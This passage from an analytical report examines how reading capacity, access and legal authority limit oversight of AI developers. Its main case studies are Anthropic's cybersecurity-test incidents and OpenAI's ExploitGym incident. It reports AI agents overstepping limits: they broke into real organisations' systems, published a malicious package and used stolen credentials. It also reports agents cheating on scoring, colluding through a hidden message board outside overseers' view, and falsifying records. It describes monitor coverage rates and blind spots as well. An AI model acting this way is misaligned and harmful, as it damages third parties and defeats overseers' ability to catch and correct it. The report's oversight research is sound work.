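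In each of these reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. The reviews improved the reports and exposed weak arguments, but so far they have not overturned a rating. The reviewers would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if it had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and a reviewer who examines a model before release does not have that evidence.

### Where access limits reviewers

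METR's early reviews depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to tell it. In 2025 the reviewers wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but they had spoken to only one by the time they published. They also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. In 2026 Anthropic still had the right to veto publication of the sabotage review. It didn't do so, and the only redaction was a reworded minor point.

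Even when a developer answers honestly, a reviewer who relies on those answers can't learn more than the developer knows. METR had asked the right question about earlier models when it asked about training pressure. According to thezvi, the August 2026 report disclosed that the scoring process had accidentally been able to see the chain of thought in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and in smaller shares for several other models. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more of these leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

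Anthropic has since let reviewers examine information directly. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, because much of the relevant information was too sensitive to publish. Results from two levels of access appeared within about two weeks of each other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the older access terms and used only the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight.

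METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. The reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to AI's own contribution. Anthropic held that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

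Members of the public can't easily decide who is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but someone who read every available page would still have to trust METR about the rest. Even the people with access were unsure, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

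METR also published this assessment late, 83 days after the Risk Report and 113 days after the date the report covers. Reading 186 pages accounts for less than one of those days.

METR has also tried starting from its own questions instead of a developer's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. An outside reviewer who works this way is less likely to overlook a danger just because the developer did, but the companies have to agree to take part.

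### Where authority limits them

Some readers understand a disclosure but can't make the developer add to it. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company for more information. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that the company had not fully answered, such as whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones and what the models' reasoning showed. An individual member of Congress can't compel a company to answer such questions.

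Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not requested one by August, and thezvi thought it should next time.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model before releasing it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The office must review the incident reports, but the law doesn't appear to require it to review the quarterly summaries. The law also doesn't require any official to approve a model.

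New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Developers who don't comply face fines in both states.

The volume of filings should be manageable. If six developers each sent California four 50-page summaries a year, reading them all would take about 34 hours. A lack of expertise could be a bigger problem, since the Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. An official without a background in AI could read every summary and still not think to ask, as METR did, whether the scoring process had access to the model's reasoning.

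The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That is more than enough people to read reports, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy, and testing models takes much more specialist time than reading about them.

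Illinois has gone furthest in requiring checks that go beyond reading the documents. Under its SB 315, large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The British research on auditors' reports suggests that readers may learn little new from the published results. The audits could still be valuable if auditors can inspect training records and question staff without the developer choosing what they see.

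## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

By the summer of 2026, some of Anthropic's transcripts of tests on its models showed Claude models breaking into the computers of outside organisations, but the company hadn't noticed. It searched them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. No group of people could have read all the transcripts, but an AI-assisted search found the first three incidents in about a day, so a shortage of reading time doesn't explain the delay well.

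### Four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted the company to start reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI developer that month to disclose that its models had hacked real organisations.

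All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it actually did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four:

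| Model | Runs | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of another organisation's machine and read one person's private information | The run used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and extracted user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
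| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software; 15 outside systems ran it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

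After missing one incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed the 9.2 million with such signs to Claude for review. A person spending one minute on each of these would need 116 years, working six hours a day and 220 days a year. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

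Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search's recall. A search that caught 80% of such incidents would catch all four about 41% of the time, and one that caught half would do so about 6% of the time. The four also came from the same company's exercises, so they may have been easier to find than other kinds of incidents. For example, an agent that did harm inside Anthropic's own network might leave no public address in its transcript, and Claude would then never have reviewed it.

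### Why nobody had looked

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by other organisations. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents for about three months. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

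thezvi used this against the August Risk Report, which argued in part that automated monitoring would reveal a model that was behaving very badly. Anthropic had failed to notice its models hacking real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look, so thezvi asked whether it could be sure of noticing next time. The criticism is fair, though the incidents are better evidence of gaps in what the monitors covered than of how well they worked where they were running.

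Someone who opened either transcript at the right place could have seen that something was wrong. Opus 4.7 wrote in its chain of thought that the website it had reached was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the exercise going. Testing before each exercise whether the machines could reach the internet would have required almost no reading, and Anthropic lists this test among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

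Anthropic would probably have spent extra reading time elsewhere, because it believed the environments were sealed and had little reason to read about what happened inside them. Someone may also have seen a warning. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar asked for a second time whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If someone saw a warning and did not pass it on, the problem was a failure to escalate, which more reading time would not have fixed.

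### What a random sample would have found

Reading a random sample of the transcripts would have been a poor substitute for the search. The first three incidents comprised six of the 141,006 runs. If people read a share *f* of the transcripts, the chance that they read at least one of the six is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

For a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, *f* has to be about 39%, or some 55,000 transcripts. If these were as long as the average *Interlock* run, they would take one person 244,000 hours, or 185 years, to read. A more realistic 1% sample, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six.

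Finding one run might have been enough, since anyone who discovered the open connection would presumably have looked for other runs with it. Finding all three incidents by sampling alone would have been much harder, because two of them consisted of a single run each. A 95% chance of drawing all three would have required reading about 97% of the transcripts. Even reading every transcript would not have uncovered the January incident, which was in the set that the agent had missed.

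When people know what to look for, a program that filters transcripts for relevant signs does much better than random sampling. In its larger search, Anthropic filtered for signs of internet access and set aside 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any. But a filter finds only what its designers thought to look for, and before July, Anthropic had apparently not thought to search for models that had reached the internet by accident.

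### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It had told the models they were offline, and they mostly wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic took these statements at face value. It was also somewhat optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company.

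By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. Their reasoning was biased towards interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they recklessly kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The researchers read the Mythos 5 transcript more closely and found that the model's chain of thought treated responses from outside systems as simulated 72% of the time and clearly identified them as real about 1% of the time. They then showed the same material, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. Those copies judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system, so the model could recognise the signs out of context.

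To test whether the stated belief was driving the model's behaviour, the researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real, and ran the model again from that point. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

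Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access appeared to be allowed. Adding a notice that it was not allowed cut the rate at which the model interacted with the real company's site from about 69% to 23%. The newest model's decision to stop, which had been a reason for optimism in July, may have been partly luck. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

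Anthropic said that its wish to disclose quickly had constrained the July analysis, and six more weeks of work overturned an important part of it. The experiments tested the models' own accounts of what they believed. Someone who had spent those weeks just rereading the transcripts would have had only those accounts to rely on.

Human reading capacity also limited the investigation. AI graders classified most of the models' answers, and the researchers couldn't check all of the results by hand. They trusted differences between experimental conditions more than any single percentage. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR is conducting its own investigation, with access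 to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### Testing the monitors on the incidents

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors, including its offline monitoring, would have caught the first three incidents. AI developers use offline monitoring on agents that work inside their own companies. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this monitoring is called offline because monitors read the transcripts only after the agents have acted. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

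| Incident | Monitor saw the chain of thought | Monitor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged; incident caught | No figure published |
| Internal research model | Incident caught | Nothing flagged |

Access to the chain of thought therefore made the monitor much worse at catching the Mythos 5 incident, but it was essential for catching the research model's. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. In OpenAI's broader tests, monitors usually did better with the chain of thought. One exception doesn't overturn that result, but it suggests running a monitor both with and without the reasoning, which would have flagged all three incidents. More reading capacity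 would not have helped with Mythos 5, since the monitor already had the relevant text.

Reading each transcript twice would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either version of the monitor. The rate matters because hacking is the assigned task in these exercises, so a monitor that flagged every attack would flag nearly every run. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

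In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), extra text had the opposite effect and made AI overseers more suspicious. Five models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which either met all of a user's criteria or broke one. The overseers could always see customer reviews that exposed any error. The researchers varied only how they labelled the evidence and how much detail about the assistant's checking came with the recommendation.

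The overseers caught 99.3% of the errors with no such account and 100% with the most detailed one, but they also rejected more of the correct recommendations. For the most susceptible model, this false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. People rechecking everything that model rejected would have to go through 960 of every 1,000 correct recommendations instead of 580. The false-alarm rates of two Claude models in the study barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced the rise in false alarms but did not eliminate it.

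These were simple errors with clearly visible evidence, and the researchers had written the accounts from templates, so the result may not carry over to a long agent transcript. Chen and colleagues do show why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a monitor. A monitor can flag more because it has become better at telling good work from bad, or because its threshold for flagging is lower. Developers have to measure missed incidents and false alarms separately to know which has happened.

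### From a flag to a human reviewer

Very few flagged transcripts reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines figures from Anthropic's recent reports. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 transcripts each week from the roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people see about one in every one to two million. OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding runs went to further review.

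If the flagged transcripts were as long as *Interlock*'s, reading 100,000 a week would take 11,000 people working full time. The later filters clearly exist because people can't read that many. However, the figures don't show that 50 is too few, since reading more would achieve little if the filters discard only harmless transcripts. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many of the dangerous transcripts are among them.

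Companies try to answer this with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harm that a misaligned agent might do. GovAI finds the published results insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weaker evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases.

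An invented example shows how much the missing numbers could matter. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 synthetic attacks, the filters pass on 60% of those, and the reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. About 43 of the 100 attacks then lead to a response, although the company could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%. Fewer real attacks might lead to a response if they look different from the synthetic ones.

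The result also depends on how much of the agents' activity the monitors read. According to ai.rud.is, which lists the rates in Anthropic's August report, monitors read all of the reasoning from common types of agent, 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tools. If attacks were spread evenly over that last category, a process that caught 43% of the attacks in the traffic monitors read would catch fewer than one in a thousand overall. GovAI asks companies to publish these coverage rates, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

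The share that reviewers escalate is worth measuring because people can see a problem and dismiss it. Automated monitors flagged some of Anthropic's training environments (the tasks on which models practise) as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of those flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers of agent transcripts make a similar judgement, though they may do better or worse.

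Reading capacity limited the review of training environments more directly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one the monitors flagged. In April the company stopped all changes for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, and returned those to use only after someone had fixed them. The pause resembles Naito's proposal to limit how much people may submit for review. It seems to have helped, although Anthropic concedes that some flawed environments still get through.

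### Monitoring since August

On 31 August, Anthropic announced a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

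Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to meet new requirements. They should verify that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation and that the exercise can be solved. They should give the model explicit prohibitions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of only stating that it has no access. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop the run if the model goes beyond the exercise.

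Blocking an action can prevent harm that offline monitoring would detect too late. The malicious package was on PyPI for less than an hour, so a reviewer who read the transcript the next day could only have helped respond to the incident. The classifier also requires little human effort, because people hear about a run only when something in it triggers an alert.

Anthropic found in September that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but it had designed them with knowledge of those incidents. An older safeguard better indicates how well a monitor catches behaviour it was not designed for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a classifier that can block individual actions by an agent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked unusually similar to an ordinary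 exercise.

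## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Eight days after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). One person would probably need more than fifty years to read the records they were given, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents and often had to trust what those agents wrote. This is probably the clearest case of reading time limiting an overseer, although OpenAI's terms also kept the investigators from examining some of the most important questions.

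### What happened at OpenAI

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. One of them found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

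A small sample of transcripts would have been enough to notice that something was wrong. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents (the exact number isn't public), about 4% of them used the board, and a random sample of 74 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. A person would still have been too slow, since a transcript of a million tokens takes over 50 hours to read, but an AI monitor could have read such a sample in minutes. Anthropic's incidents were far rarer, so a sample of the same size would have been less likely to include one.

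Working out what 1,200 agents had done together was much harder. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, with the full chains of thought, and a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files. Reassembling the fragments left roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

### How long the records would take to read

OpenAI removed some exact quantities from the published report, so any estimate of reading time is rough. Wijk and colleagues describe most transcripts as very long, "often many millions of tokens". The table assumes averages of one million and three million tokens, 25 words per message and 400 words per page.

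| Material | Amount | Hours at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, without the files | 63,000 | 110 |
| Transcripts averaging 1 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens | 68,000 |
| Transcripts averaging 3 million tokens | 3.9 billion tokens | 205,000 |
| Reports by the AI analysts | At least 1,000 pages | 28 |

Reading six hours a day, 220 days a year, one person would take 52 years to get through the transcripts on the lower assumption and 155 years on the higher one. Some of the text may be repetitive, which would shorten the job, but a reader would also have to stop constantly to work out what the agents meant.

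Three people reading six hours a day for six days have 108 hours in total. That is about enough time to read either all the messages or two transcripts of a million tokens each. The investigators surely worked longer days, but even with three times as many hours, they could have read only about half a percent of the transcripts.

Reading the messages alone would not have been enough, because they were terse strings of abbreviations whose meaning usually depended on what the writer had been doing. One recurring label looked like the name of a project phase. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

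### What people read and what AI read

The main analysts were agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed further agents of their own. The investigators eventually ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents at no benefit to oneself. A sweep worked as follows:

1. Sol read each transcript in sections and listed the passages that best showed the behaviour.
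2. It explained each passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and looked up some of them in the original transcripts.
4. That agent wrote a report on how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most striking examples.

The investigators read as much of these reports as they could, along with many of the messages and parts of many transcripts. Analysts had picked most of these parts, but some were drawn at random or suggested by OpenAI's researchers. The investigators also interviewed nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth.

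OpenAI provided the computing for this work free; it would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices. At $50 an hour, $400,000 would have paid people to read about an eighth of the transcripts once, using the lower estimate of their length. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, more than a million times a person's reading speed. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that normally limit Sol's handling of hacking material.

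The investigators then struggled to keep up with the analysts' own output. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it difficult to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had little time to use the latest results of three of the twelve sweeps. Two of those covered large joint projects and how agents organised their teams, both central to the incident. By Simon's rule the analysts saved attention, because they took in far more text than they produced. But 28 hours of reading is still about a quarter of the 108 hours available, and the investigators also had to interview people, design the analysis and write their own report.

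### Checks that needed little reading

The investigators' most useful check was to have an analyst try to trace 100 randomly drawn messages to the transcripts in which agents had written them. They did this on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter.

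Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing. Even someone who had carefully read all 285 transcripts could not have known this from them alone. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

With the larger set, an analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 new messages and probably the right agent for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because one failure in 100 messages is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. The analyst also had instructions to try creative methods if its first search failed, which may have encouraged some false matches. Still, the improvement over the earlier set is far too large for either problem to explain.

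The investigators also tested their timeline. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so they estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To measure the error, they hid a known time, estimated it from the times around it, and compared the two. Over about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within roughly 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These cases came mostly from stretches with many known times, so the real errors are probably larger. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which gave the investigators some evidence from outside their own data.

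Both checks worked because there was a right answer to compare with, namely whether an agent had written a message. Whether the agent was trying to deceive someone is a matter of interpretation, and a person usually has to read a good deal of the surrounding text to judge it.

### Where the AI analysts went wrong

Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten results were real examples, and none of those agents went on to alert anyone. The number of examples the sweep missed is unknown.

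Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and described the change as something harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators suspect that their report is too charitable to the agents in places and may exaggerate how well they worked together.

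Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents, while an unreleased research model made up nearly all the rest. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make an analyst more inclined to collude. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that agents had falsified, and the investigators' first scan for deception had missed them.

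The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can study by hand. But they say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Without AI, they could have read only a tiny part of the evidence well.

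### Experiments on reviewing with AI help

Controlled experiments also suggest that AI help makes reviewers more accurate but exposes them to new kinds of error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This supports keeping a person in the process, at least when the person can inspect the whole piece of code, but a multi-day agent run is much harder to inspect.

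The form of the help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. Sol's reports to the investigators were closer to the first kind of help, since they included ratings, explanations and conclusions. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people who read a summary of an AI's reasoning likewise trusted the AI more but scored no better.

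A second AI opinion is less valuable if both models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would give about 33% if each question had four options. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models shared many errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

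This could explain Sol's charitable write-ups, but so could the transcripts themselves. A transcript presents events as the agent saw them, so any reader who summarises it closely may repeat the agent's excuses. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their instructions to the analysts, which suggests that the analysts' resemblance to the agents was not the whole problem.

### Better ways to use AI analysts

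One precaution is to use models from more than one developer as analysts. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the serious episodes in a set of transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the episodes will be missed by both. If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, that rises to 10%, which is much worse but still half the original rate. Using a second model helps only if someone looks into the cases where the two disagree, which takes more human time.

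Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed them to use another company's model. A developer has a reason to refuse, since the transcripts contain the private reasoning of an unreleased model. Running an open model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid sending the transcripts to a competitor, though an open model might analyze them less well.

Analysts should also link each claim to the passage that supports it. Sol's sweeps partly did this by listing individual transcript entries, but the investigators found short passages hard to interpret alone. A link should therefore open at the relevant point and show enough of the surrounding record to make sense of it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations, suggests looking at about five turns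 either side of a moment of interest, though a run lasting several days may need far more.

The guide also recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building any automatic search. In its worked example, the researchers had 1,247 transcripts of hacking exercises and wanted to know how often models had refused to continue. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", then read transcripts and found that models also refused in many other ways. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had the same difficulty with the many names for one device. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling short and long transcripts, successes and failures, and deliberately including rare but important groups.

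Human spot checks are practical if misleading accounts are common. If one in twenty of the analysts' accounts is misleading, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and takes about ten hours at ten minutes each. The checker should also sample passages that the analysts did not flag. Planted examples of misconduct, like the synthetic attacks that companies use to test their monitors, would show whether the analysts report such conduct and how they describe it.

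### Scope and access

Critics of the investigation thought OpenAI's terms limited it more than reading time did. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The critics also thought three people were far too few for an incident of this size.

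Within those dates, OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Reading more material would not have let them answer those questions under the agreement.

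The outside investigators also couldn't run the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had to rely on what the agents had written. They couldn't rerun edited transcripts on the model, which is partly how Anthropic had revised its diagnosis of its own incidents.

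Access improved during the inquiry. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. It invited the investigators back twice, and each visit led them to expand and revise the report substantially. They had more time and more data on each return, so it's impossible to say exactly how much each contributed. Missing data was clearly the early obstacle, since the transcripts they had on the second visit contained only a minority of the attack-related activity. By the third visit they had nearly all of it, and for the questions they were allowed to ask, reading time limited them more than the data did.

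### Who controls the published account

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than a hundred in the private version. It also gave feedback on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Critics argued that a report on these terms is not truly independent, because the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited again. Some wanted a neutral body with legal powers like those of air-crash investigators.

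The investigators knew that a report which made OpenAI regret its openness could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the free computing, describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and state that, except where the report indicates otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their findings. Readers can't verify that last statement, but it is more useful than silence because the investigators had the right to say so if OpenAI had redacted something important.

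Two of METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show that terms for outside reviewers still vary a good deal. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and they expect different terms in future.

| Inquiry | What the outsiders could see | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, and staff | Could redact non-public information; the investigators could state whether important material was missing |
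| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the incident involving OpenAI's agents and how to anticipate others. He stressed that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators who rely on the investigation without seeing the transcripts are relying partly on Sol's reading of them, through a report that OpenAI could redact. Unlike the investigators, they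 could change the law to give outsiders a right to more access.

METR does not appear to have published its parallel investigation of Anthropic's incidents by early December. Its initial eight weeks of access ended in early November if they began on 9 September, when Anthropic described the agreement.

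## AI-written mathematics and machine-checked proofs

A written proof contains its whole argument, so a competent reader with enough time can work out whether it holds without seeing a developer's files or a model's internal activity. In 2026 AI systems began writing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, which makes mathematics an unusually clear case of reading time limiting oversight. Software has also gone further in replacing the reader in mathematics than in any other field, because a small program can check a proof of any length. But people still have to read the statement that the program checked and decide which results deserve their attention.

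### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, usually giving the proof as a series of hints that Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. For example, if one line establishes A and another establishes that A implies B, the kernel confirms that the two As match before accepting the conclusion B. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

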